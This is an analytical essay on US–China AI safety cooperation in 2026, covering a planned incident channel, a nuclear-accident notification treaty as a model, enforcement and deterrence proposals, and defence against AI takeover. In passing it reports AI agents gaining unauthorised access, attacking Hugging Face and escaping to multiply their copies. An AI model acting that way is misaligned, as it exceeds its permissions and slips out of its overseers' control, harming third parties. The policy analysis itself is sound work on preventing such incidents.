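On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of what Trump calls "super intelligence", along with a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts. They are nearly identical, but the Chinese text keeps the term "AI" and puts the next exchange in November rather than the American text's "by November".

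Neither government has published rules for the channel. In mid-November it was still unknown who would staff it and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the accidental shutdown of a hospital.

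Triolo's trigger would cover an agent that broke into an American server without doing any damage, while Chan's would probably leave it out. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but more of them, and each one might reveal something about a company's unreleased model. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects this information. He also points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, since neither can warn the other about incidents it does not know about.

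Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen and that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The meeting on 19 November produced fewer known results. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has a single sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication on its safety risks and for human control. It does not mention the channel. The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on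 human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes that agreement. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue.

An agreement on military decisions might prevent an AI from starting a war on a false alarm, but it would not have stopped the Alibaba agent, which made no military decision. The channel agreed in September would be more useful for that kind of accident, as would the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected, but there is no public record of progress on either.

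### What a nuclear warning treaty suggests

After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation first. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months, and the Soviet Union, China and the United States had ratified it by the end of 1988.

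The convention applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to escape, across a border and could endanger people in another country. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, exact place and nature of the accident, and then the information other countries need to limit the harm. Each party must name a contact point that is always available. States may report accidents involving nuclear weapons but don't have to.

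An AI convention could copy much of this without asking China to accept the coalition's rules on developers. It could define a reportable incident by the danger to other countries, require contact points staffed day and night, and use an international body to pass warnings to countries outside the American-Chinese channel, such as Japan or Brazil. The exemption for weapons might help persuade military powers to sign, but it would leave a serious gap if armies ran some of the most capable agents.

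Early warning could matter even more for AI than for radiation. OpenAI took about nine days after the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its agents were responsible. If the number of copies of an escaped agent doubled every day, a nine-day delay would leave about 500 times as many copies to remove.

A government has less reason to admit to an AI accident than to a nuclear one. Neighbouring countries can measure radiation and trace it to the reactor, so staying silent only delays discovery. An AI agent can look like an ordinary hacker and work from a server in a third country, so a government may say nothing in the hope that nobody will ever trace it. If the regime's members became better at detecting such agents, governments outside the regime would be more likely to warn them, because they would have less chance of keeping an accident secret.

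The convention also does nothing to make reactors safer. A similar AI agreement would reduce the damage from an accident in China, but it would make one less likely only if laboratories learned from one another's reports.

### Preventing outsiders from building dangerous systems

Those who think warnings and defences will fail want to stop the dangerous system from being built. Scher and colleagues would therefore enforce their halt even against countries that refused to join it. They assume that no defence would work against a superintelligence that escaped, so it must be stopped before it exists. They also assume members can find a large training project in time, because it needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

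The agreement Scher and colleagues propose has China as a founding member, so its enforcers would mostly face weaker states. A coalition without China would have to enforce the ban against a nuclear power with its own AI industry. Sanctions might not be enough, and an attack on Chinese data centres could start a war. Scher and colleagues could answer that a war would be less terrible than extinction. That argument is persuasive only if the attackers are confident both that the Chinese project would end in extinction and that destroying it would do more than postpone the danger. If they were wrong about either, they might start a disastrous war for nothing.

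Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that great powers deter one another. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They recommend nonproliferation against terrorists and other rogue actors. States would track advanced chips, guard model weights against theft, and encourage companies to build safeguards into their models.

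This kind of deterrence depends on attack being easier than defence. If China could hide or protect its data centres, the threat of sabotage would no longer deter it. Deterrence also requires rivals to recognise a dangerous project early without mistaking harmless projects for dangerous ones.

Even if both conditions hold, a threat can influence only what people decide to do. It might persuade China to give up a vast training run that its rivals consider reckless, but it would do much less to prevent an accident in work that nobody considered reckless, such as training an agent to write software. The nonproliferation measures have a similar gap, since no government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

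Wang, now the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If he is right, rivals would have to deter one another from building such systems at all, because a state that succeeded would be in as much danger as everyone else.

### Relying on a stronger defence

Amodei would have the coalition stay ahead and defend its members with better AI. Bessent has similarly called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Both assume that a defender with a stronger system can beat an attacker with a weaker one. Hacking provides some support for this, since a better model can find a flaw before a weaker one does. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would have the same kind of advantage, because it could use far more computing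 power than an agent running on stolen servers.

One weakness is that a laboratory's stronger model protects a hospital only after the hospital has installed the patch, and patches have lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. An AI that attacked with a pathogen would be harder still to stop, because even a better model cannot make a vaccine instantly, and people would fall ill in the meantime. The defence also depends on members keeping control of their own strongest systems, which must act quickly and with broad permissions to be useful. A coalition that rushed to keep its lead could lose control of one of these systems itself.

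In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. Their strategy does not depend on keeping the lead in AI. Part of their plan is to make the systems AI depends on more resilient. A coalition could do much of this within its own territory, without having to provoke or trust China.

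Nobody knows how much protection such preparations can give. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another RAND paper as optimistic that safeguards could protect American infrastructure even against a superintelligence. The post adds that a successful defence would work whether the AI was acting on its own or for a hostile state. No superintelligence exists to test such a defence against, but members can test their networks against existing agents, including Chinese open-weight models, and repair what those agents break.
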